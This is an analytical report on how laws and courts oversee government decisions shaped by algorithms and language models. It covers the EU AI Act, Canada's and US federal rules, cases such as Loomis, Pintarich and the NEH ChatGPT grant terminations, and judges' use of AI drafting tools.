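According to figures in the judgment, reviewers who checked cases individually found that at least five out of six people identified automatically in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The reviewers were therefore not approving every match, but the figure does not show whether they accepted the right people. The ruling interprets one directive in the light of EU fundamental rights, so it does not directly bind a benefits office. However, it shows that a court can require much more than a competent person with the power to override the system.

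### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including simple rule-based ones. Departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Systems at levels I and II, whose effects are likely to be reversible and brief, may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

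Other duties increase with the level. In the directive's original version, staff using a level III or IV system had to complete training, and at level IV the department also needed a way to verify that they had. At both levels, departments had to give refused applicants a meaningful explanation with the decision.

Level III starts above 50% of the maximum impact score, but a department that reports enough safeguards gets a 15% reduction. A system with a raw score of 55% can therefore drop to level II, where no person has to make the decision. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but it is questionable because the department fills in the questionnaire itself.

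In the United States, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or otherwise significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, monitoring, staff training and suitable human oversight. Affected people should also have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate.

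An agency might argue that a score is only one consideration, not a principal basis for its decisions. Its chief AI officer can also waive a required practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum does not cover state courts, so it would not have applied to the Dane County trial.

### Which conditions an inspector could check

The table compares how far each rule would let an inspector check the four conditions for effective authority.

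| Rule | Information | Competence | Time and power | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Instructions and explanations of the output | Whether the design supports it | Power to override, but not time | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | System logs | Training records | Assigned authority, but no minimum time | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No | An explanation, if the person asks |
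| Passenger-data ruling | Criteria for reviewing a match | Partly, through those criteria | Weight given to the officer's finding, but not time | Records of the processing |
| Canada, levels III and IV | System documentation | Training | A human final decision, but not time | An explanation of refusals |
| US memorandum | Test results | Training | Oversight, in general terms | Partly, through appeals |

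None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, although time is among the easiest conditions to check. An inspector could have discovered the problem in Poland by dividing counsellors' working hours by the number of interviews they held, without knowing anything about the software.

### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised that officials could depart from the output, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". He made two objections to all of them.

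The first claim is that people cannot do what the policies expect, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and to override it in the right cases. The record of the mid-Atlantic bail judges supports this claim, but the Allegheny call screeners and the knee clinicians suggest that oversight can work when people have good independent evidence, which a legal duty to oversee does not supply.

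Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can defend an unreliable fraud model by pointing out that a human makes every decision, and blame the human when something goes wrong. The objection holds even if officials are fairly good at catching errors, because the agency would still have an excuse for using a model that makes too many. Green would instead require institutions to justify using an algorithm in the first place.

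Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires more than a person's presence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as a capability standard, under which someone must actually be able to override the system. He doubts that regulators can verify this, since they see only that someone was assigned and trained. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, looks to contractual liability for a solution.

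Before introducing a fraud model, an agency could test whether its officials are able to oversee it. It could give them 100 closed files, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores, and their usual time to review them. If they caught only 4 of the 20, the agency could hardly claim that they could oversee the model effectively. The EU AI Act does not expressly require such a test, but a regulator could reasonably ask for one, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively".

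Another reply is that oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. Providers must also manage risks, check their data, document the system and make it sufficiently accurate. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after these steps. This answers the charge that the Act relies on officials to compensate for a bad model, but officials must still catch the errors everyone else missed, which are likely to be the hardest to recognise.

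### What the human is for

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human should do. They distinguish nine roles. A person may correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, justify decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take responsibility. A person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, help people deal with the system, or keep a job that automation would otherwise remove.

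Green's objection about human ability mostly concerns correcting errors. An official who phones the hostel resident and listens to her may treat her with more respect than software could, even if the call never changes the outcome. But under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That role is largely corrective, so evidence that people miss errors counts heavily against relying on human oversight.

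The roles also require different working conditions. An overseer who is supposed to take responsibility needs enough control to deserve the blame, and one who is supposed to slow decisions down needs a manager who does not reward speed. An inspector would learn little from a test with planted errors about whether an official treats applicants with respect, and might start instead by counting how many applicants the official spoke to before refusing their claims.

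## How do courts review decisions that AI output has shaped?

Courts usually become involved only after someone has lost a claim and sued, whereas an inspector can visit a benefits office before anything goes wrong. Few legislatures have told judges what to do when a score or a chatbot contributed to a decision, so judges mostly apply doctrines that earlier courts developed for officials who relied too much on colleagues, advisers or fixed policies.

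### Four older doctrines

In common-law countries, an applicant can often challenge a decision on one of four grounds. The table applies them to the hostel resident's claim.

| Doctrine | What the official must not do | How she could break it with the score of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised delegation | Let somebody without the legal power make the decision | She signs whatever a contractor recommends |
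| No fettering of discretion | Apply a rigid rule where the law gives her a choice | She refuses every claim above 80 and hears no exceptions |
| Adequate inquiry | Decide without taking reasonable steps to get the information she needs | She never finds out that the address is a hostel |
| Adequate reasons | Leave the applicant unable to tell why she lost | Her letter mentions "doubts" about the address but does not explain them |

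The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained the rule on fettering in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* in 1970. The company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each. The ministry refused it an investment grant because ministry policy excluded items costing less than £25. The Lords upheld the refusal, reasoning that officials who handle many similar applications may follow a policy if they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

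By that standard, an agency could adopt a cut-off of 80 if its officials would still consider the hostel resident's tenancy agreement. An applicant would find it harder to challenge an agency that has no such policy but whose officials refuse nearly every claim above 80. With no written rule to attack, the applicant would have to argue from statistics, and these can show that decisions closely match the scores even where the scores have little influence, as in Dane County.

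### Warnings about a secret score

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores among several reasons for refusing probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis could check the answers that went into the scores, but Northpointe, the tool's developer, kept secret how it weighted them.

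Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score does not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Finally, the court required a written warning with the scores, covering five points:

- The method is a trade secret.
- The scores describe groups, not individuals.
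- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders too high.
- Nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this warning learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. If studies have "questioned" the scores of minority offenders, she still doesn't know whether to treat a 9 as an 8 or ignore it. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment argued that the warning would probably not make judges meaningfully more sceptical, partly because it doesn't indicate how strong the criticisms are. The knee trial, in which a general warning did not fully protect clinicians, supports that view. The warning might be more useful to defence lawyers, who can cite it to argue that a score deserves little weight.

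The requirement of independent reasons is also easy to meet. A sentencing judge nearly always has other reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Suppose a high score raises the chance of prison from 40% to 60% for defendants with similar files. The judge could truthfully list reasons for prison unrelated to the score in every case, even though a fifth of the defendants went to prison because of it.

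The judge in Loomis's case said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but his own account is weak evidence of that, just as the knee clinicians' denials were weak evidence.

### Must somebody have thought about it?

An Australian court has considered whether there can be a decision if nobody reached a conclusion. In December 2014 an officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered some details into a program that produces standard letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept about A$839,000, including interest, from a taxpayer named Pintarich. He paid on time. The office then told him he still owed interest, because the officer had never decided to waive it and had not seen the letter before it went out.

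Two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had reached the conclusion in it. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with agencies that decide partly or wholly by machine, and that an agency should not be able to disown what looks like its decision because an officer was thinking something else.

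Here, the rule that somebody must think before deciding protected the agency, although it sounds like a protection for the public. It could also harm the hostel resident, because if software refused her claim without any human input, the agency might argue that there was no decision for her to challenge. Australia's parliament has partly addressed this problem by providing that the output of an approved program counts as an official's decision in areas such as social security.

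The majority's test also requires very little thought. An official who glances at the 87 and clicks "refuse" has reached a conclusion, so she would probably pass it.

### An algorithm on its own

Italian courts considered a more complicated program after a school reform in 2015. The education ministry used an algorithm to place thousands of teachers, and some had to move to distant provinces while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 that agencies may use algorithms but that judges must be able to review the algorithms' rules in full. The teachers won because the ministry had not made it possible to understand how the software placed them.

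In December 2019 the Council of State added that an algorithm may not be the only basis of an administrative decision. A person must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. The Council drew this rule from European data protection law but applied it as a general principle of public administration.

The December ruling concerns what an official is able to do, so it would not necessarily have helped unemployed people in Poland, where counsellors could change a profile but rarely did. The April ruling may have more practical effect, because a teacher who knows the rules can show that the software did not follow them, and a judge can then correct the placement without asking whether an official had checked it.

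South Africa's High Court reviewed a system that left even less room for human judgement. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Regulations issued in 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases made the results of automated checks final. The software looked for income in bank records and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit could count as income even if it was a loan or money for somebody else. An official could have corrected such a mistake by asking the applicant.

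On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala of the North Gauteng High Court declared the regulations behind the automated checks unconstitutional and invalid in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The judge also found the online-only rule irrational, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two groups that brought the case.

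The ruling has had little practical effect so far because the government's appeal suspended it. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the social security agency hired six banks to carry out means tests until July 2027, starting on 1 March 2025, five weeks after the judgment. Roberts (2026) reported that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The order remains suspended until that court rules.

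At the hearing, a lawyer for the government argued that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The concern is reasonable if officials have to review every case, because the agency checks about 15 million people every month and would need roughly 7,800 full-time staff to spend five minutes on each check. The lawyer accepted that outdated databases could exclude people wrongly, but pointed out that those people could appeal. The agency could limit human review to those appeals, which would take far fewer staff.

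### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The government in the South African case openly defended its automated checks, but American officials in a case about grants tried to distance themselves from a chatbot's answers. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May that the US government had acted unlawfully when it ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

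The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Congress gave its chair the power to award grants, with advice from a council of private citizens. In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI. Two young DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, neither of whom had experience with grants, then took over the review.

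Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas.

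Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the lists but did not know that ChatGPT had helped produce them. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

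### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon found three separate violations:

- **The First Amendment**, because the government penalised grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for a perceived association with the Biden administration.
- **The equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment**, because it used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
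- **A lack of statutory authority**, because Congress had given DOGE no power over the agency's grants.

The third ground is close to the doctrine against unauthorised delegation. The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf", relying on his email, DOGE's rejection of his advice and his inability to explain why some grants had survived. Although McDonald had formal authority, the effective decision-maker in this part of the ruling was DOGE, which was unauthorised and used ChatGPT as its tool.

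The government also suggested that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox described its answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. McMahon compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in a brief: "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She held that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

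This holding makes it much harder for a government to blame its software. The holding does not depend on how carefully an official reviewed the output. If Fox had thought hard about every answer and agreed with it, the government would have been just as responsible for cancelling a grant because it concerned Black history.

In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) argues more broadly that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the results. That is good advice, but the ruling does not require it. McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law against arbitrary agency decisions, so she did not rule on whether relying on ChatGPT was itself arbitrary. Ascher also writes that DOGE based all of the more than 1,400 terminations on the chatbot's outputs. But McMahon counted 1,057 grants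 that DOGE had marked as DEI, and DOGE ended the others because they dated from the Biden years.

The case is now before the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the issue as whether the terminations violated equal protection. In a statement on the ruling, ACLS (2026), the council of scholarly societies that brought one of the lawsuits, mentions its own separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. McMahon ordered the NEH to withdraw the termination notices, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The agency had begun restoring grants by the end of June, according to MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

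### Checking that the system works

McMahon did not have to decide whether the law required DOGE to check how reliably ChatGPT could identify DEI grants, but a doctrine in English law could raise that question directly. It comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. In 1976 a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the new council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to help.

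The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could manage without them.

Huq, writing in December 2026, would extend this duty to the reliability of AI systems. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A benefits agency that uses a fraud score to decide claims would therefore need better evidence about the score than one that uses it only to sort files.

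English courts do not enforce the duty strictly. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard is flexible enough, because an authority that relies heavily on a system may be acting irrationally if it knows nothing about the system's reliability.

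Huq's reply works well if the agency never tested its model, but less well if it tested too little. Suppose the agency found the fraud model accurate on average but never checked claims from shared addresses. A court might conclude that a reasonable authority could have stopped testing there, and the hostel resident would lose. Under Craig's stricter approach, the court could decide for itself whether the missing test mattered, given what a wrongly refused applicant stands to lose. This would protect her better, though judges would need more technical help.

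The Court of Appeal considered a similar question in a 2020 case about South Wales Police. The force had used facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept the details confidential. The court held that this breached the force's statutory duty to consider equality, and that the manufacturer's secrecy did not excuse the failure. In *Loomis*, secrecy led only to a warning. The police case rested on a different duty from the one in *Tameside*, but it shows that judges can require an authority to investigate its software. They can also check fairly easily whether it has done so, because testing produces records.

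### What the record leaves out

Courts find it much harder to establish whether an official thought about a case. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in a long dispute over the fees livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees without considering the evidence himself. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear". By the time the dispute returned in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record. The Court said he should not have been questioned this way, because officials deserve the same protection as judges from such questions.

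American officials must therefore consider the evidence, but courts usually presume that they have. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption with strong evidence of bad faith, and a court can order more disclosure if the agency's record is incomplete. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered a fuller record, and the government handed over about 3,700 more. Lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. Someone who has lost a small benefit could rarely afford a lawsuit on that scale, and might not know that the agency had used AI.

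With such a record, a court can often establish who is responsible for a decision, since that depends on statutes, emails and who approved the final list. The official's own judgement leaves less evidence. Suppose the official who refused the hostel resident swears she read the file, and her letter gives plausible reasons. A judge can decide whether those reasons are legally adequate and send the claim back if they are not. But the file and the letter could look the same whether she weighed the tenancy agreement carefully or searched for reasons after seeing the 87.

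Fox had copied ChatGPT's answers word for word, and many were absurd, which helped McMahon find that DOGE had not meaningfully reviewed them. A more capable model would have given better explanations, and a more careful official might have rewritten them. Either would have made the lack of review harder to prove, even if the official had thought no more about the grants than Fox did.

Courts could reduce this problem by making the agency prove what its officials did, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber. An agency could then lose because it had kept no record of the review, even if the official had read every page.

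## What happens when judges use language models?

Courts may ask an agency to prove that its officials reviewed a case, but they rarely have to prove that their own judges did. A judge's written opinion has traditionally been the evidence that the judge thought about the case, but a language model can now write that opinion.

A draft judgment comes with the facts found, the rule applied and the result explained, all of which a score leaves to the official. Suppose the hostel resident appeals and a model drafts the tribunal's decision. The draft says that she "has not established" where she lives, which puts the burden of proof on her. It lists the earlier claims from the same address but omits her tenancy agreement. The judge corrects a date, checks the two cases cited, softens a sentence and signs. The judge's corrections are real, but she makes them within an account of the case that she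 did not choose, and she would have to open the file to notice the missing agreement. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, calls this the "First Draft Trap".

The effect of a language model's draft on a judgment depends on what the judge already knew. In 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put its answer in a judgment. Avery recounts that Birss had been about to write much the same paragraph himself, so he could have recognised a wrong answer. A judge new to the subject could have pasted in the same paragraph without being able to check it, and readers could not tell the difference from the judgment.

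### Who uses them, and for what

The best figures come from the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in late 2025 and received 112 replies. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, which 30.0% of judges reported for themselves and 39.8% for their clerks and other staff. Document review came next, at about 16% for both judges and staff.

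Few judges reported using AI for the tasks most relevant to this report. Of the 110 who answered the question, two said they used it to draft orders, opinions or other case documents, two to make decisions, and five to inform their decisions. These numbers are probably too low. Fifteen judges, more than a quarter of those who ticked "I don't use AI in my work", had said a few questions earlier that they used one of the listed tools, in three cases weekly. Some judges also did not know what their clerks did.

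About a third of judges permit their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it and a quarter have no official policy. Some of these policies have exceptions, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). One judge who permits AI bans staff from using it to generate the content of orders and opinions, and another who prohibits it lets clerks use it for research on Westlaw, a legal database.

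Judges may be using AI more often for drafting. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported in March that federal judges were increasingly exploring AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. Even a procedural history requires judgment, because the judge decides which events are important enough to mention. Figures from outside the United States are rougher. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, cites a UNESCO survey in which 44% of "judicial operators" used generative AI for work, but that category includes lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges.

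### Two withdrawn orders and a footnote

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in schools, named parties who were not in the lawsuit and relied on statements that did not appear in the record.

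According to the trade site PYMNTS, both judges later acknowledged that staff had used AI. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, Neals said an intern had violated his chambers' policy by using ChatGPT for research, and Wingate said a clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Each said the document had gone out before the usual review.

The lawyers caught these errors because they knew who their clients were and could look up the quotations. They would have found it much harder to show that a draft framed the dispute badly or omitted a useful fact, since human judges make those mistakes too. Known incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often judges sign drafts they have not thought through.

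The next public criticism came from the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, a Texas election law case decided on 12 February 2026. In a footnote, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026), the court noted that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an "adjunct" in a Texas election case, though the court was not certain it was this one. Quoting Grassley, the court said that AI must not be a substitute for legal judgment, and added that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment.

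The trial judge was Xavier Rodriguez, who also co-wrote the survey of federal judges. *Judging AI* (2025), an article about his experience of the trial, describes testing generative AI on the trial's thousands of pages of evidence and having it produce rough drafts of an opinion. Testing AI on the evidence does not mean relying on it to decide the case, and Rodriguez has said he uses AI to draft rulings only after reaching his decision. The footnote did not identify anything he had done wrong. Its two demands can also conflict, because a judge can avoid the appearance of outsourcing by saying nothing, whereas Rodriguez drew the criticism because he had talked about his methods.

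### A model that ignores sympathy

A judge who adopts a model's drafts also adopts its tendencies in deciding cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) studied these tendencies by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case was based on the appeal of a Yugoslav army chief convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. The legal question was whether his support had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

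In their original experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave some judges a precedent that required specific direction, which favoured overturning the conviction, and gave others one that did not, which favoured upholding it. They also varied legally irrelevant details about the defendant, who was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

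| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| Law students | Stronger than for the judges | Weaker than for the judges |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

The federal judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, though with only 31 judges the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy, but its responses still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant. Other leading models gave largely similar results. Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeated an experiment on which state's law should govern an accident claim. Human judges in the original experiment had also paid little attention to the law.

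The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. They discussed precedent and policy, although precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. Opinions were therefore poor evidence of why judges decided as they did long before language models could write them. They were better evidence that someone had worked through the arguments, since writing an opinion required it, but a generated opinion doesn't show that anyone did.

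If judges signed half of such a model's drafts unread and decided the other cases as before, the 45-point gap would shrink to about 22 points. Many lawyers would welcome this, since sympathy should not legally count in such a case. But outcomes would change without any change in the law, and readers could hardly detect it from the judges' opinions, which had never mentioned sympathy.

Posner and Saran think that whether the model is a better judge depends on old disputes about what judging is. Their blog post about the paper's first version, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), sounds more confident. It is a summary written by Anthropic's Claude, which they edited lightly. The post suggests that departures from strict law are "essential features" of judging. It also suggests that AI could be valuable where strict rule-following is desirable, but the two professors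 added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases. They disclosed Claude's role and visibly corrected it, which most judges don't do. Even so, a reader cannot tell which of the unbracketed sentences they firmly believe and which they merely let stand.

### What a draft does to the judge

Posner and Saran tested a model working alone, so their results indicate what a draft might contain but not how a judge would respond to it. To measure that, researchers would have to give judges the same case file with drafts that reach opposite conclusions, then compare their rulings. Experiments on judges and AI have not yet done this.

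Older research makes a strong effect plausible. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study that tested 167 federal magistrate judges for anchoring, the pull of a number or view that a person sees first. In one part, judges estimated damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Those who first considered a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000 awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion. A draft judgment differs from this kind of anchor because it includes reasons, which could make it more persuasive or easier to criticise.

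The largest trial of language models in courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in its use. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology, and the third received only the general course. A district with median exposure to judges who had both JudgeGPT and training in its use resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

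The judges' opinions contained more AI-generated text, but the researchers found no loss of quality. Appeals fell slightly, and writing scores rose slightly. These results are encouraging for a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, where a long delay is itself an injustice. They are weaker evidence that the judges were still making the decisions themselves. A language model did part of the quality scoring, and such models produce fluent prose most easily. Litigants may also be less likely to appeal a well-written judgment, even if the judge did not examine their evidence. Specific training shifted use away from open-ended legal questions and towards summarising and improving text, which Mehmood and colleagues consider more likely to preserve judges' control.

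It is unclear whether AI summaries are safe. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. With highlighting, readers use the document itself, so they can also see what the model did not mark.

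The paper's own randomised trial tested an assistant for reviewing debt claims that the defendant has not answered. The tool supplied highlights and citations, and its users became faster and more accurate. Lawyers caught the mistakes in the two withdrawn orders, but good review matters especially in these debt cases because there is no opposing lawyer to catch a mistake.

### Rules that leave a record

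Several courts have written rules for judges who use language models. The judge remains responsible under all of them, but the rules differ in how much evidence of the model's use they produce.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling that ordered an insurer to cover an autistic child's care and included answers from ChatGPT. The Court found no breach of due process because the judge had used the tool after reaching and justifying the decision. It said that judges must verify what AI produces, must not let it replace human reasoning and must disclose where and how they used it. The finding depended on when the judge used ChatGPT, but disclosure in the ruling cannot establish this, because a judge could consult ChatGPT first and still present its answers after the reasons.

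Under Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, from March 2025, a judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the decision, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for monitoring and possible audit. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance, last revised in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for what they issue but does not generally require them to describe their preparatory work, so outsiders have little to check.

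In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted an AI policy for the state's lower courts. It bans using AI to reach findings or judgments, and requires courts to record every permitted use and how a person verified the result.

| Rule | Duty on the judge | Evidence it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Disclose and verify | A statement in the decision |
| Brazil | Review and take responsibility | An automatic internal log |
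| England and Wales | Take personal responsibility | None in particular |
| Kerala | Never use AI for findings or judgments | A log of permitted uses and checks |

Disclosure helps the losing party most, because she can look for mistakes typical of a model and raise them on appeal. But it depends on judges recognising that they have used AI, and the fifteen inconsistent answers in the American survey suggest that they often do not. The Fifth Circuit's footnote also gives them a reason not to disclose it. Even when a judge does disclose, a statement such as "I used AI to help draft this judgment" does not distinguish Birss from a judge who read nothing.

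A duty to verify would have prevented the two withdrawn orders if somebody had followed it. Verification works well for citations and quotations, which a clerk can look up, but poorly for omissions, because a judge can confirm every sentence in the hostel resident's draft without discovering the tenancy agreement.

Bans are easiest to enforce against systems that a court has to buy. Brazil's resolution also forbids tools that predict reoffending from people's traits or behaviour as a basis for judicial decisions, which seems to cover a score like the PSA. An inspector could find such a tool in a court's contracts. Kerala's ban on using AI to reach findings is much harder to enforce, because a judge can consult a chatbot on a private phone and write up the answer by hand.

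Brazil's log is the most promising of these measures because it does not rely on the judge's memory or candour. A log of the prompts, drafts and times could show whether the judge had written down a conclusion before requesting a draft, but recording only that she used AI would add little to disclosure. The log is internal, so a litigant may never see it, and American courts might refuse to release such records because of the protection from questioning described earlier.

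### Would flawless reasoning be enough?

These rules assume that an AI-drafted judgment is acceptable if a judge has checked it and its content is right. Avery calls accuracy, bias and transparency the "easy" problems of AI in law, because people can at least imagine solutions. His "hard" problem is whether perfectly reasoned AI output would be law in the full sense.

He gives two main arguments that it might not. The first is that law consists partly of people giving reasons to each other. A woman who contests a fine in small-claims court is owed a person who listens to her and answers, and a correct printout does not provide this. The second is that legal judgement requires a first-person point of view. Somebody must be able to hold the reasons as their own, hear criticism of them and accept blame.

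Avery also ran an experiment in which he gave people the same ruling about a public park and varied only how the court had produced it. People saw less moral authority in the ruling when AI had done the research and drafting, and somewhat less even when AI had done only the research. He compares this to two identical apples, one of which nobody recognises as food. If part of being an apple is that people treat it as one, the unrecognised apple may not really be an apple.

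Public trust matters to courts, but it cannot be what makes a particular ruling legitimate. In the comparison, the text of the ruling stayed the same and only readers' beliefs about its origin changed. If people got used to AI drafting and their ratings recovered, Avery's argument would imply that the rulings had become law again, even though courts were still producing them in the same way.

A legal positivist, who thinks law gets its validity from its source, would reply that a judgment is law because an authorised judge issued it. Avery reasonably answers that this establishes validity but not legitimacy. A judge who signs a stack of unread drafts issues valid judgments, but the losing parties still have a serious complaint.

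The best view is that legitimacy depends on who adopts the reasons, not on who wrote them. Avery's argument about the first-person point of view counts against a machine as the judge. It is much weaker against a machine that drafts for a judge who has heard the parties, tested the reasons against the evidence and is prepared to defend them, because the judge supplies the point of view that the machine lacks. The woman contesting her fine gets what she is owed if the judge listens, decides and then has a model write up the decision, but not if the judge ignores her, even if the judge writes every word.

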